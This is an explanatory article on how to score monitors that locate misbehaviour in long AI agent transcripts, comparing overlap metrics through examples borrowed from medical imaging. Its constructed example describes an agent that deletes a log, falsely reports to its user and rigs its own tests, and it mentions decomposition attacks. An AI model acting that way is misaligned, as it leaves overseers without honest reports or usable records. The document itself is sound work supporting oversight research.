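# How to score monitors that locate misbehaviour in long agent transcripts

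## What a monitor that locates misbehaviour must output

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads the state of its task, writes some text or calls a tool such as a browser or a code interpreter, reads what the tool returns, and repeats until it finishes or hits a limit. A monitor is a second system, usually another language model, that reads the record of a run and reports whether the agent misbehaved, for example by deleting a log or faking a test result. Some monitors only give a verdict on the whole run, while others also point to the passage where the agent misbehaved. A verdict is simple to score because it is either right or wrong, but a pointer can be partly right. It can cover too much text, land a few steps late, or catch one instance of misbehaviour and miss another in the same run. Anyone who scores pointers therefore has to decide how much credit to give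 a partly right one, and different decisions can change how the same monitors rank.

### The transcript and its length

The monitor reads a transcript, meaning the full ordered log of a run. Such a log can include instructions and user messages, the model's replies and reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes, according to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI, the evaluation group METR and others. A step is one numbered unit of the log, such as a message or a tool call with its result, and a span is any contiguous stretch of the log. Much of the text is not the agent's own. A single command can return pages of program output, and any misconduct may be in the command.

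Agent transcripts are long. Dubois and colleagues illustrate their guide with attempts at forty hacking puzzles, and each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times and released logs with 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, about 115,000 per run. That average probably overstates how much a person would have to read, because an agent usually sends its earlier text again with each new call. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 test transcripts, and many transcripts from the institute's automated tests fill dozens of pages. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose work on one machine-learning paper generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in tasks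 delegated to sub-agents.

If a monitor flags a transcript of this size without locating the misbehaviour, the reviewer must still search the whole transcript. This takes scarce expertise and requires her to connect events far apart in the log, a problem Pilditch and colleagues call a "human attention bottleneck". If she gives up before she reaches the relevant passage, she will dismiss a true alarm as a false one. A location also helps her recognise false alarms. Dubois and colleagues warn that automated log readers sometimes report content that is plainly absent. They recommend requiring these readers to cite the relevant lines, which reduces such errors and gives a human something to check.

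### Detection and localization

A monitor can be good at detection, which is deciding whether a transcript contains misbehaviour, and poor at localization, which is identifying the span or step where it occurs. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measured both on the same transcripts. Some of these record decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts and the agent carries them out one after another. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on these attacks, meaning that they scored a random harmful transcript as more suspicious than a random benign one about 95% of the time. Pramod and colleagues also tested whether the monitor's first flag fell between the agent's first commitment to anything harmful and the execution of the final goal, and every monitor did poorly. In these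 transcripts, the user intends the harm, not the agent.

Many test sets measure only detection or only localization. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) covers detection and explicitly leaves out localization, using yes-or-no labels to avoid ambiguity. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes only failed runs, and each of the 1,000 test transcripts in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains at least one error. These last two sets cover ordinary errors rather than deliberate misbehaviour. Because every transcript in them contains something to find, a monitor never has to decide whether to raise an alarm, and it can score well even if it constantly raises false alarms on innocent runs.

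*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which studies errors in reasoning, tested a monitor that judges step by step. The monitor flagged about 82% of clean traces and identified the exact first error in 28% of faulty ones. The false alarm rate is high partly because a flag on any step counts as a flag on the whole trace, so each additional innocent step adds another chance of a false alarm. If each innocent step independently has a 1% chance of being flagged, a clean run of 156 steps, the mean length in Zhang and colleagues' dataset, has a 1 − 0.99^156, or about 79%, chance of at least one false flag.

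### Forms an answer can take

The smallest output a monitor can give is a single step number. Zhang and colleagues ask for the earliest step that introduced a decisive error which the agent never repaired. In their runs, a median of 48 steps follow that step, so the failure often shows up far from where it began. A single step number suits a run with one root fault, but if the agent committed several offences, the monitor can report only one of them.

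A monitor that returns a set of steps or spans avoids that restriction. Wang and colleagues divide each run beforehand into about twelve stretches, in each of which the agent pursues one local goal, and the monitor returns the numbers of the faulty stretches. Token spans don't require dividing the text in advance. The monitor gives a start and an end anywhere in the transcript, so it can mark half a message or one line of a long command. It can also rank passages from most to least suspicious and let the reviewer decide how far down the list to read.

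Finally, a monitor can score every chunk of the transcript. The monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested assign a suspicion score from 1 to 10, averaged over several samples, to each message they judge. The answer is the first message whose score reaches a chosen threshold. Scores per chunk contain the most information, because the coarser answers can be derived from them but not the reverse. Sorting the chunks gives a ranked list, applying a threshold gives a set, and taking the highest score gives a single step.

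A score that a monitor computes after reading everything up to message 40 may describe the run so far rather than message 40 itself. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) states that its training labels use an annotated key step in each failed run, but that its model predicts the risk of each prefix of the run, not the location of the key step. A jump in such scores marks when the evidence became sufficient, which can be well after the misbehaviour.

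### Counting tokens

The usual way to score a marked span is to count tokens. The scorer compares the monitor's answer with the gold label, a reference annotation consisting of one or more offending spans. It counts true positives (TP), which are tokens the monitor marked inside the offending spans; false positives (FP), which are tokens it marked outside all of them; and false negatives (FN), which are tokens inside the offending spans that it left unmarked. For example, if an offending span has 100 tokens and the monitor marks 80 tokens, 60 of them inside the span, then TP = 60, FP = 20 and FN = 40.

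| Measure | Formula | Small case |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: the share of marked tokens that are offending | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.75 |
| Recall: the share of offending tokens that the monitor marked | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.60 |
| F1: the harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.67 |
| IoU, intersection over union: tokens both marked and offending, divided by tokens that are either | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0.50 |

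F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The reciprocals are (TP + FP)/TP and (TP + FN)/TP, which add up to (2TP + FP + FN)/TP. Dividing 2 by this sum gives the formula in the table.

None of the four formulas includes true negatives, the benign tokens that the monitor correctly did not flag. Nearly all the tokens in a long transcript are benign, so a measure that gives credit for true negatives, such as plain accuracy, gives a high score to a monitor that never flags anything.

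F1 and IoU measure the same quantity on different scales. *Metric Hub* (2026) gives the conversion as IoU = F1/(2 − F1), so they always rank monitors the same way on a single transcript. Their averages over several transcripts can give different rankings. Suppose one monitor has an IoU of 0.5 on each of two transcripts, and another has 1 on the first and 0.05 on the second. The second monitor has the higher mean IoU (0.525 against 0.5) but the lower mean F1 (0.55 against 0.67). It is also safer to check a metric's formula than to rely on its name. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) reports that a well-known contest on cell images had labelled the formula for IoU as precision, and that influential later papers copied the mistake.

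That example comes from medical imaging because researchers there have long used these measures. A program that outlines a tumour assigns each pixel of a scan to the tumour or to the background, and the scorer compares the program's outline with an expert's. *Computer-Assisted Analysis of Biomedical Images* (2021) defines true positives as the overlap of the two regions, false positives as the part that only the program outlined, and false negatives as the part that only the expert outlined. Replacing pixels with tokens gives the definitions above. Imaging researchers call the resulting F1 the Dice score, and *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2021) states that the two are identical.

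A transcript is in this sense an image one token high. The number of dimensions makes no difference, because the formulas use only the three counts. Shuffling a scan's pixels in the same way for program and expert leaves the Dice score unchanged. *Position* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that, for sensor readings over time, F1 over single time points likewise equals the one-dimensional Dice coefficient. Token F1 therefore shares any fault of the Dice score that comes from counting pixels. The tasks also correspond, with a verdict on the transcript matching classification of a whole image, marking tokens matching segmentation, and finding each separate offence matching object detection.

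### Three monitors on one transcript

Suppose an agent produces a 200,000-token transcript that contains three offending spans. The agent deletes a log in a span of 60 tokens, gives its user a false report in a span of 400, and rigs the tests meant to check its work in a span of 9,540. Together the spans make up 10,000 tokens, or 5% of the transcript. Monitor A marks exactly the longest span. Monitor B marks both short spans and the first half of the longest. Monitor C marks the whole transcript.

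| Part of the transcript | Tokens | Marked by A | Marked by B | Marked by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log deleted | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| False report | 400 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Tests rigged | 9,540 | 9,540 | 4,770 | 9,540 |
| Innocent text | 190,000 | 0 | 0 | 190,000 |

### The choices behind a score

To rank the monitors from these counts, someone must first choose the unit to score, how much weight to give each span, how to score near misses and clean transcripts, and how much to penalise the reading each monitor requires.

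A monitor can locate misbehaviour by token, step or larger stretch. Counting tokens gives a long tool output more weight than a short command. Counting steps gives them equal weight, but the result then depends on how the logging software divided the run. A random guess hits a given stretch about one time in twelve in the transcripts of Wang and colleagues, and a given step about one time in 156 in those of Zhang and colleagues. Equal accuracy on the two sets would therefore not mean equal skill.

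A pooled score counts every token equally, so the rigged tests weigh 159 times as much as the deleted log. A region-weighted score gives each offending span the same weight, regardless of length. Length is an unreliable guide to seriousness, since deleting a log takes only one line but may be the worst act in the run if the log recorded the other misbehaviour.

Scoring near misses requires a rule for when a marked span counts as finding an offending one. Zhang and colleagues report that their best method scores 24.1% when the step must be exact and 37.4% when it may be up to five steps off. Pramod and colleagues use a window instead of a fixed tolerance. In one of their transcripts, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data at message 68. A first flag at either message earns credit, but one at message 1 is too early and one at message 71 comes after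 the harm is done. Some offences also have more than one defensible location. In the constructed case, evidence elsewhere in the transcript shows that the report is false. A monitor that marks both the report and that evidence helps the reviewer, but scoring by token count treats the marked evidence as false positives.

Token-level recall is undefined on a clean transcript because there are no offending tokens to find. Token-level F1 is undefined if the monitor marks nothing, and it is 0 if the monitor marks anything, whether one token or all 200,000. The scorer has to adopt a convention for these cases or score clean transcripts separately. Pramod and colleagues score them separately. They count any flag on a clean transcript as a false alarm, and they compare monitors at a setting where fewer than 10% of clean transcripts are flagged. They avoid F1 over transcripts because it changes with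 the base rate, the share of all transcripts that contain misbehaviour, which is far higher in a benchmark than in real use.

The monitor and the human reviewer both have reading to do. A monitor that rereads the whole run so far at each of 156 equally long steps reads the equivalent of 12,246 steps, about 78 times the transcript. The reviewer has to read every marked token, whether or not it is part of the offence. Of these, F1 and IoU penalise only the tokens that are not part of it. On the rigged tests, both metrics give a higher score to a monitor that marks all 9,540 tokens than to one that marks a single 60-token passage in which the agent says what it is about to do. A reviewer who wants to confirm the offence and move on may well prefer the second monitor.

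## Constructed examples of overlap scores favouring long spans

The constructed transcript contains three offences: the rigged tests, the deleted log and the false report. Monitor A marks only the rigged tests, yet its token F1 of 0.976 is by far the highest of the three monitors. Monitor B marks the deleted log, the false report and half of the rigged tests, and its F1 is 0.687.

| Monitor | What it marks | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
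|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The rigged tests only | 1.00 | 0.954 | 0.976 | 0.954 |
| B | Both short spans and half of the rigged tests | 1.00 | 0.523 | 0.687 | 0.523 |
| C | The whole transcript | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.095 | 0.050 |

A reviewer who reads only what A marked misses the deleted log and the false report, but she would find all three offences by following B's marks.

### How length enters the score

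Let L₁, L₂ and L₃ be the lengths of the offending spans, L their sum, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ the share of each span that the monitor marked. The monitor then has rᵢLᵢ true positives in span i, and its pooled recall is

(r₁L₁ + r₂L₂ + r₃L₃) / L = (L₁/L)r₁ + (L₂/L)r₂ + (L₃/L)r₃.

Pooled recall is therefore the average of the recalls on each span, weighted by the span's share of the offending tokens. The weights are 0.006 for the deleted log, 0.04 for the false report and 0.954 for the rigged tests. Monitor B's pooled recall is 0.006 + 0.04 + 0.954 × 0.5 = 0.523.

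If a monitor marks no innocent text, its IoU equals its recall R, and its F1 is 2R/(1 + R). If such a monitor misses only the deleted log, its IoU drops by 0.006 and its F1 by 0.003, differences that would be lost to rounding in most results tables. A monitor that marks exactly the two short offences gets an F1 of 0.088, lower than the 0.095 that Monitor C gets for marking the entire transcript. It would score higher if it missed both offences and marked any 461 tokens of the rigged tests, less than 5% of that span.

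A did cover 95% of the offending text, and that may be exactly what matters to someone who wants to strip such text out of a body of transcripts. But the score is misleading if read as a measure of how many offences the monitor found.

### The same fault in medical images

Researchers who score outlines of tumours and cells have illustrated this case several times. In their 2021 collection of examples, Reinke and colleagues show an image with three structures. One program outlines one structure accurately and misses the other two, while another covers all three less accurately. The first program gets the higher Dice score, although the second would be much more valuable clinically if the structures were tumours. The comparison between Monitors A and B has the same form.

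That example mixes two effects, missed structures and loose outlines. A figure in the 2023 catalogue by Reinke and colleagues isolates the effect of size. The image holds one large structure and three small ones. One program outlines all three small structures perfectly but misses the large one. The other finds only the large one, yet gets a much better Dice score. When the large structure is left out of the calculation, the first program scores better. The catalogue attributes this result to choosing a score without regard to how much the structures differ in size. It also includes a program that finds one structure of three, and attributes that case to a wrong choice of problem, because the user wanted to know which objects the program detected but applied a score meant for how well it marked pixels.

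### Short spans scored alone

Scoring each offending span separately stops a long span from dominating the score, but it penalises the same placement error more heavily on a short span. Suppose a monitor marks a span of the right length L but places it s tokens too late, with s smaller than L. The overlap is L − s tokens and the union is L + s, so the IoU is (L − s)/(L + s). A shift of 10 tokens gives a 20-token span an IoU of 10/30, or 0.33, and a 2,000-token span an IoU of 1,990/2,010, or 0.99. The two mistakes are equally harmless to a reviewer, since she sees the offence as soon as she starts reading.

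Reinke and colleagues show the same effect with a one-pixel difference, which barely changes the Dice score of a large structure but substantially changes that of a small one. They consider this undesirable because the correct outline is often unknown. In another of their examples, two annotators outline the same small structure slightly differently at the edge, and the Dice score between their outlines is only 0.7. A program that scored 0.7 against either annotator might be as good as a human.

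IoU also penalises cutting a span short more than extending it by the same amount. If a monitor cuts 5 tokens off each end of a 20-token span, its IoU is 10/20, or 0.5. If it adds 5 tokens at each end, its IoU is 20/30, or 0.67. Tuning a monitor on such a score will push it towards marking short spans generously. That may be acceptable, as ten extra tokens add almost nothing to a reviewer's reading time, but a developer should know that part of the gain came from padding.

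*Boundary IoU* (Cheng, Girshick and colleagues, 2021) shows some of this volatility with real annotators, using objects in photographs that two people outlined independently. One example compares a refrigerator with a wing that has less than a hundredth of its area. At the same magnification, the two people's outlines differ by a similar amount on both objects, yet their IoU is 0.97 on the refrigerator and 0.81 on the wing. This is only one pair of objects, but it agrees with an older study that the paper cites, in which two people's outlines of the same object were seldom further apart than 1% of the image's diagonal, whatever the object's size.

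Overlap scores favour large objects because an object's area grows with the square of its width, while its outline grows only in proportion to its width, so errors at the edge make up a smaller share of a larger object. The effect is stronger in text, because a span has only two ends however long it is. If edge errors stay the same size, an object with a hundred times the area loses about a tenth as much IoU to them, while a span a hundred times as long loses about a hundredth as much. Whether annotators misplace the ends of short and long spans by equal amounts is an empirical question.

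### Scoring only the edges

Cheng and colleagues propose Boundary IoU, which excludes the interior of each outlined region. It keeps only the pixels within a distance d of each region's own edge and computes the IoU of the two resulting bands. It gives 0.87 for the refrigerator and 0.81 for the wing, much closer together than the earlier scores.

For text, the band consists of the first d and the last d tokens of each span. If d = 20 and the 2,000-token span is shifted by 10 tokens, the two bands share 10 tokens at each end and together cover 30, so the score is 20/60, or 0.33. The 20-token span lies entirely inside its own band, so it keeps its ordinary IoU, also 0.33. For long spans and a small shift s, the score is (d − s)/(d + s), which does not depend on span length.

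With d = 20, this score reverses the order of monitors A and B. Each of the three offending spans contributes 40 tokens to the reference band. Monitor A matches 40 of these 120 tokens and scores 0.33. Monitor B matches all 80 tokens from the short spans and 20 from the start of the rigged tests. It also wrongly marks an ending halfway through the rigged tests, which adds 20 tokens to the union, so it scores 100/140, or 0.71. Monitor C scores 0 because no offence starts or ends where the transcript does. Every span longer than 40 tokens now carries equal weight. This is specific to text. In an image, a larger object still has a longer outline, so edge scoring weakens the bias towards large objects without removing it.

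However, Boundary IoU does not depend on what happens in the middle of a span. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a disc and a ring with the same outer edge, which Boundary IoU treats as identical if the ring is exactly d pixels thick. A monitor that marked only the first 20 and last 20 of the 9,540 tokens in the rigged tests would likewise get a perfect score on that span. Cheng and colleagues suggest reporting the lower of ordinary IoU and Boundary IoU, which here is 0.004. In their experiments, ordinary IoU was lower in only about one case in a thousand, so this safeguard rarely changes the score for images.

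It isn't obvious that a transcript monitor should lose so much for a hole. Reinke and colleagues point out that a score that ignores holes can be useful where experts cannot settle whether a tumour has a dead core. An offending span in a transcript may likewise run from the command that rigs a test to the message reporting success, with thousands of tokens of program output in between. Annotators will differ on whether to include that output, and a scorer who doesn't want their choice to decide the result has some reason to prefer a score based on the span's edges.

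If the distance d is large enough to take in whole spans, Boundary IoU becomes ordinary IoU, while a very small d penalises disagreements that no annotator could avoid. Cheng and colleagues set d at 2% of the image's diagonal, about 15 pixels, a value at which the median score between two expert annotators was above 0.9. Someone scoring transcripts could set d the same way, by having two people mark a sample.

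Two older edge scores can give misleading results. Trimap IoU scores only what falls within a band on both sides of the reference outline. It would give about 0.5 to Monitor C, which marks the whole transcript, because half of each band lies inside an offence, but only 0.33 to Monitor A, which finds one offence exactly. The other score counts an edge as correct if it lies within a fixed tolerance. In Cheng and colleagues' simulations, this score fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over a small range of errors, and a serious mistake on a small object could still get full marks.

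The choice of score also changes what a developer concludes about a system's weaknesses. Cheng and colleagues tested Mask R-CNN, a widely used program known for blobby outlines, and gave it the true box around each object so that only the outline could be wrong. They report average precision, which uses an overlap score to decide which objects the program got right. The program does better on large objects than on small ones under ordinary IoU (66.0 against 44.9), but worse when average precision uses the lower of the two scores (25.9 against 44.8).

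### Pooling or averaging over transcripts

The same weighting appears again when a test set has many transcripts. A scorer can compute one IoU from the total true positives, false positives and false negatives across all transcripts, or compute an IoU for each transcript and average the results.

A hypothetical test set contains a hundred transcripts with one offence each. In ninety-nine of them the offence is a 60-token deletion, and in the last it is a 9,540-token stretch of rigged tests. A monitor that finds only the rigged tests has a pooled IoU of 9,540/15,480, or 0.62. A monitor that finds all ninety-nine deletions but misses the rigged tests has a pooled IoU of 0.38. If IoU is instead computed for each transcript and then averaged, the first monitor scores 0.01 and the second scores 0.99.

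Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, found a milder version of this in photographs of streets. They compared two programs, DeepLabV3 and UNet, on the pixels that belong to trucks. UNet has trouble with large trucks close to the camera but can pick out small objects. DeepLabV3 leads by 81.5 to 65.6 when all images are pooled, but only by 53.9 to 53.0 when each image that contains a truck counts equally, a difference within the variation between training runs. Over all classes of object, DeepLabV3 leads by 80.1 to 77.1 on the pooled score, but UNet leads by 75.4 to 75.3 when scores are averaged over the classes within each image and then over the images.

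These averages, which the paper calls fine-grained, come in several forms. One averages the classes within each image first, which gives more weight to classes that appear in many images. Another averages each class over its images first and then averages the classes, which gives every class equal weight. For transcripts, the first form would let a common offence such as a false report dominate a rare one such as sabotage.

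Clean transcripts need their own scoring rule. In images with many classes, Wang, Berman and colleagues leave out an image's score for any class that its labels do not contain, even if the program predicted that class there. The mistake still lowers the score for another class, because the misclassified pixels belong to that class and count as missed. A transcript has only offending and innocent text. If a scorer copied the rule and reported only the score for offending text, false alarms on clean transcripts would not be penalised. For tasks with a single foreground class, they instead give a score of 0 when the program marks anything in an image with no foreground.

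Averaging over transcripts does not correct the imbalance inside a transcript. The scores of Monitors A, B and C stay the same, because there is only one transcript to average. Wang, Berman and colleagues acknowledge this limit and also offer a score per object. A wrongly marked pixel belongs to no particular object, so they divide the false positives among the objects in proportion to their sizes. In their data the averages per image and per object were usually very similar, which is reassuring for street scenes but need not hold for transcripts in which one offence is 159 times as long as another.

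Volatile scores on short spans also affect the average. In an example with four images, Reinke and colleagues obtain an average Dice score of 0.82, even though the one image with a small structure scores much lower. They recommend reporting small and large structures separately. The 2023 catalogue also warns about test cases that are not independent, since an average over images that come mostly from one patient mainly describes that patient. A set of transcripts with fifty runs of one task and a single run of each other task has the same problem.

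Readers often cannot tell which method produced a published figure. Reinke and colleagues found that TorchMetrics, a popular software package, pooled all the pixels in a data set by default when it computed Dice, so users could pool without choosing to. The choice also affects how developers build systems. Wang and Dai (2025), in *RankSEG-RMA*, describe a method that selects pixels to maximise the score per image, and they warn that it can lower the pooled score. They say pooling is more common but prefer the score per image because pooling can hide a failure to detect small but critical objects.

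### Does Dice neglect small lesions or favour them?

Two imaging papers seem to disagree about whether Dice favours large regions, but they can both be right because they pool different things. *Ensemble of Multi-sized FCNs to Improve White Matter Lesion Segmentation* (Wang, Smith and Liu, 2018) reports that a program optimised for a high Dice score tends to overlook small lesions. *The Hidden Label-marginal Biases of Segmentation Losses* (Liu, Dolz and colleagues, 2021) concludes that training with Dice is biased towards small regions.

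Wang, Smith and Liu worked with brain scans in which some lesions fill one or two voxels (the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels) and others fill thousands. All the lesions in a scan form a single foreground, and Dice gives every foreground voxel equal weight. Missing a tiny lesion therefore lowers the score much less than missing a huge one, just as missing the deleted log lowers it less than missing the rigged tests.

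In their results on real scans, a network that read the scans in small blocks found 82% of the individual lesions and had a Dice score of 77.7, while one that used large blocks found only 74% but scored 80.4. Lesion size only partly explains this, because the small-block network also raised many more false alarms. Its F1 score, counted over whole lesions, was 57, against 71 for the large-block network. Their best combined system had a Dice score of 81.3 overall, 65.8 on small lesions and 86.7 on large ones, so the overall score is a poor guide to performance on small lesions.

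Liu and colleagues compare Dice with cross-entropy, another quantity that developers minimise in training. Standard cross-entropy sums a penalty over every pixel, so a class that covers 1% of the image supplies about 1% of the terms. Dice divides the overlap for each class by the size of that class's true and predicted regions, so missing half of a small class is penalised as much as missing half of a large one. Liu and colleagues also split the logarithm of Dice into two terms. One rewards agreement with the labels, and the other, for a single foreground class, grows with the predicted area, which pushes the network towards small regions. They do not compare small and large lesions within the same foreground.

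The constructed transcript shows both effects. Unlike plain accuracy, F1 keeps the large amount of innocent text from dominating the score, but within the offending text it still favours the long span.

The scorer can change where one effect ends and the other begins by changing the classes. Suppose each of the three offences had its own labelled type, the monitors named each type correctly, and the scorer averaged the F1 scores for the three types. Monitor A would get (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.33, and Monitor B would get (1 + 1 + 0.67)/3, or 0.89. The scores change, although no token has, because the rigged tests and the deleted log no longer share a denominator.

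### How often the bias changes a ranking

A constructed example proves that a score can mislead and shows how, but it cannot show how often, because its author chose the lengths and the errors. Cheng and colleagues similarly caution that the artificial errors in their simulations may not resemble those of real programs.

The best evidence here suggests that the bias seldom matters much for images. Wang, Berman and colleagues trained 15 models and ranked them by their average position over ten data sets. Replacing the pooled score with the average per image and class changed the ranking only slightly and locally, and the two ways of averaging per image produced identical rankings. The truck comparison is thus an unusually clear case. But positions averaged over ten data sets can hide a reversal on one of them, and these models were all general-purpose programs trained in the same way. Transcript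 monitors may differ more, since one might search for suspicious commands and mark a line at a time while another judges whole phases of a run.

Pooled recall can reverse the order of two monitors only if the offending spans differ in length and each monitor does better on some of them. A monitor that marks a larger share of every span than the other does will have the higher recall however the spans are weighted. The constructed transcript meets both conditions. Anyone with a labelled test set can check for them by computing each monitor's recall separately on the short and long spans and seeing whether the lead changes.

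## Experiments that score regions instead of pixels

If each offending span counts equally, Monitor A no longer benefits from the length of the rigged tests. The simplest score of this kind is any-overlap recall, the share of offending spans in which the monitor marked at least one token. Monitor A, which marked only the rigged tests, finds one of the three offences, while Monitors B and C find all three.

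A finer score averages how much of each span the monitor covered. Researchers who build programs to find defects in manufactured goods call this per-region overlap, or PRO. If there are K offending regions, C₁ to C_K, and P is everything the program marked, then

PRO = (1/K) Σₖ |P ∩ Cₖ| / |Cₖ|,

where the bars count pixels or tokens. *The MVTec 3D-AD Dataset for Unsupervised 3D Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2021) describes PRO as particularly useful when defects vary greatly in size. Monitor A gets (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.33, Monitor B gets (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or 0.83, and Monitor C gets 1.

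PRO ranks A and B in the order a reviewer would probably choose, but it ranks C first. PRO is a form of recall, so the 190,000 innocent tokens that C marked do not lower C's score. A region score therefore needs a separate penalty for false marks.

### Ways to charge for false marks

Defect researchers limit the false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent pixels that the program marks. The program gives every pixel a suspicion score. The scorer picks a threshold, marks everything above it, and computes PRO and the false-positive rate. Repeating this at many thresholds gives a curve of PRO against the false-positive rate. The final score, AUPRO, is the area under that curve up to a limit U, divided by U so that a perfect program gets 1:

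AUPRO = (1/U) ∫₀ᵁ PRO(z) dz,

where PRO(z) is the mean coverage when the false-positive rate is z. Bertoldo, Ameln and colleagues (2024), in *AUPIMO*, note that the ordinary ROC curve over pixels has the same horizontal axis and also averages the coverage of each region, but weights each region by its size. The usual limit for AUPRO is 0.30.

Jaus, Seibold and colleagues (2024), in *Every Component Counts*, charge for false marks locally. Their score, connected-component Dice or CC-Dice, assigns every pixel of a scan to the nearest labelled tumour, which divides the scan into cells with one tumour each. The scorer computes Dice separately in each cell and averages the results:

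CC-Dice = (1/K) Σₖ 2|Pₖ ∩ Cₖ| / (|Pₖ| + |Cₖ|),

where Pₖ is the part of the program's marks that lies in the cell of region k. In a transcript, the border between two cells would fall halfway between neighbouring offending spans.

A scorer can also count whole regions. A matching rule pairs marks with offending spans. Each pair is a true positive, each unpaired mark a false positive and each unpaired span a false negative, and the usual formulas then give precision, recall and F1 over regions. Panoptic quality (PQ) multiplies this F1 by the mean IoU of the pairs:

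PQ = (mean IoU of the pairs) × TP / (TP + ½FP + ½FN).

The original PQ pairs a mark with a span only if their IoU is above 0.5. Großkopf, Kundu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Redefining Instance Matching* that this threshold makes the pairing unambiguous. A mark with an IoU above 0.5 must cover more than half of the span, and two marks that do not overlap cannot both do that.

| Monitor | Any-overlap recall | PRO | AUPRO, limit 0.30 | CC-Dice | Region F1 | PQ |
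|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0 |

The AUPRO column is calculated by joining the points of each curve with straight lines, and C's CC-Dice by assuming that each cell holds a third of the innocent text. For region F1, any overlap between a mark and a span counts as a match, but each mark and each span can be matched only once.

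Every score that penalises false marks ranks B first. Region F1 is still lenient towards C, because its single large mark matches one offence and so doesn't count as false. C could even get a perfect F1 by leaving one innocent token unmarked in each gap between offences, which would split its mark into three that each match one offence. Requiring even a low minimum IoU for a match would stop C from getting credit for the two short spans.

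### The erosion experiment

Jaus and colleagues tested CC-Dice on an artificial scan with three spheres of different sizes. They started with perfect outlines of all three and removed the smallest outline layer by layer until nothing was left. Dice barely changed, but CC-Dice fell to about 66%, the average of two perfect scores and a zero. They also started with perfect outlines of real tumours in whole-body scans and found that deleting the outlines of a patient's ten smallest tumours hardly affected Dice.

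PQ changed less smoothly in the same experiment. It dropped abruptly when the shrinking outline's IoU with the sphere was no longer above 0.5, then stayed flat as the outline shrank further. PQ rose when the outline vanished, because there was no longer a remnant to count as a false positive, although the sphere was still unmatched.

Monitor B runs into the same problem. Its mark on the rigged tests has an IoU of exactly 0.5, and a match needs more than that, so its PQ is 2/(2 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.67. One more correct token would raise its PQ to 0.83. Removing the mark would raise it to 2/(2 + 0.5), or 0.80, so B would score higher by leaving the rigged tests unmarked than by correctly marking 4,770 tokens of them. Jaus and colleagues object to this in settings where a miss does more harm than a false alarm. B's CC-Dice, by contrast, would fall from 0.89 to 0.67 if it dropped the mark.

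### The same programs scored both ways

Several studies score the same trained programs by pixel and by region, all of them on images.

Jaus and colleagues trained four programs on AutoPET, a set of whole-body scans in which patients have about ten tumours on average. nnU-Net ranked first on both scores, with 67.5 on Dice but only 47.4 on CC-Dice. UNETR beat DynUNet on Dice, 41.6 to 33.5, but lost to it on CC-Dice, 28.0 to 30.5. On HECKTOR, a set of head and neck scans with about two tumours per patient, the two scores differed by at most 0.1 for all three programs tested. Likewise, the size bias would not affect the score for a transcript with only one offence.

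Photographs show a similar pattern. In *Small Objects Matters in Weakly-supervised Semantic Segmentation*, Mun, Lee and colleagues (2023) re-scored existing programs with an IoU that weights every object in a class equally. The program with the highest pooled score, 72.7, got 60.5 on the new score, while one with a pooled score of 70.4 got 60.7. That reversal is too narrow to mean much, but on small objects alone the second program led by 23.2 to 14.7, a difference that neither overall score reveals.

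Kundu, Kofler and colleagues (2026), in *Instance Awareness of Multi-class Semantic Segmentation Loss Functions*, found a clearer conflict between Dice and PQ. They trained nnU-Net with twelve different objectives and tested each version on 260 brain scans. The version with the best mean Dice, 0.646, had a PQ of 0.306. The standard version had a lower Dice, 0.594, but a higher PQ, 0.381. Much of the gain in Dice came from the cavity left by surgery, which appears in only 26 of the scans. Someone choosing by Dice would have picked a version that was worse at finding small tumours, because PQ on small regions fell from 0.229 to 0.153. PQ on large regions hardly changed.

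*Learning to Look Closer* (Bouteille, Jaus and colleagues, 2025) adapted CC-Dice into a training objective that treats every lesion as equally important, and compared it with the standard objective on five sets of brain scans. On BraTS, a set of 369 scans of patients with brain tumours, the new objective raised recall over lesions from 0.451 to 0.529 but lowered precision from 0.771 to 0.052, meaning that most of the program's marks were false. Dice stayed at 0.917, so it did not reveal the increase in false marks.

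In a follow-up, *UnionCE*, Bouteille, Jonske and colleagues (2026) used a different matching rule and found a milder version of the same effect on ISLES, a set of 1,453 scans of stroke patients. They also introduced a training objective, UnionCE, that gives false marks their own weight.

| Data set | Training objective | Dice | Recall over lesions | Precision over lesions | F1 over lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
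| BraTS | Standard | 0.917 | 0.451 | 0.771 | 0.493 |
| BraTS | Based on CC-Dice | 0.917 | 0.529 | 0.052 | 0.084 |
| ISLES | Standard | 0.655 | 0.656 | 0.654 | 0.592 |
| ISLES | Based on CC-Dice | 0.651 | 0.706 | 0.312 | 0.368 |
| ISLES | UnionCE | 0.644 | 0.647 | 0.729 | 0.624 |

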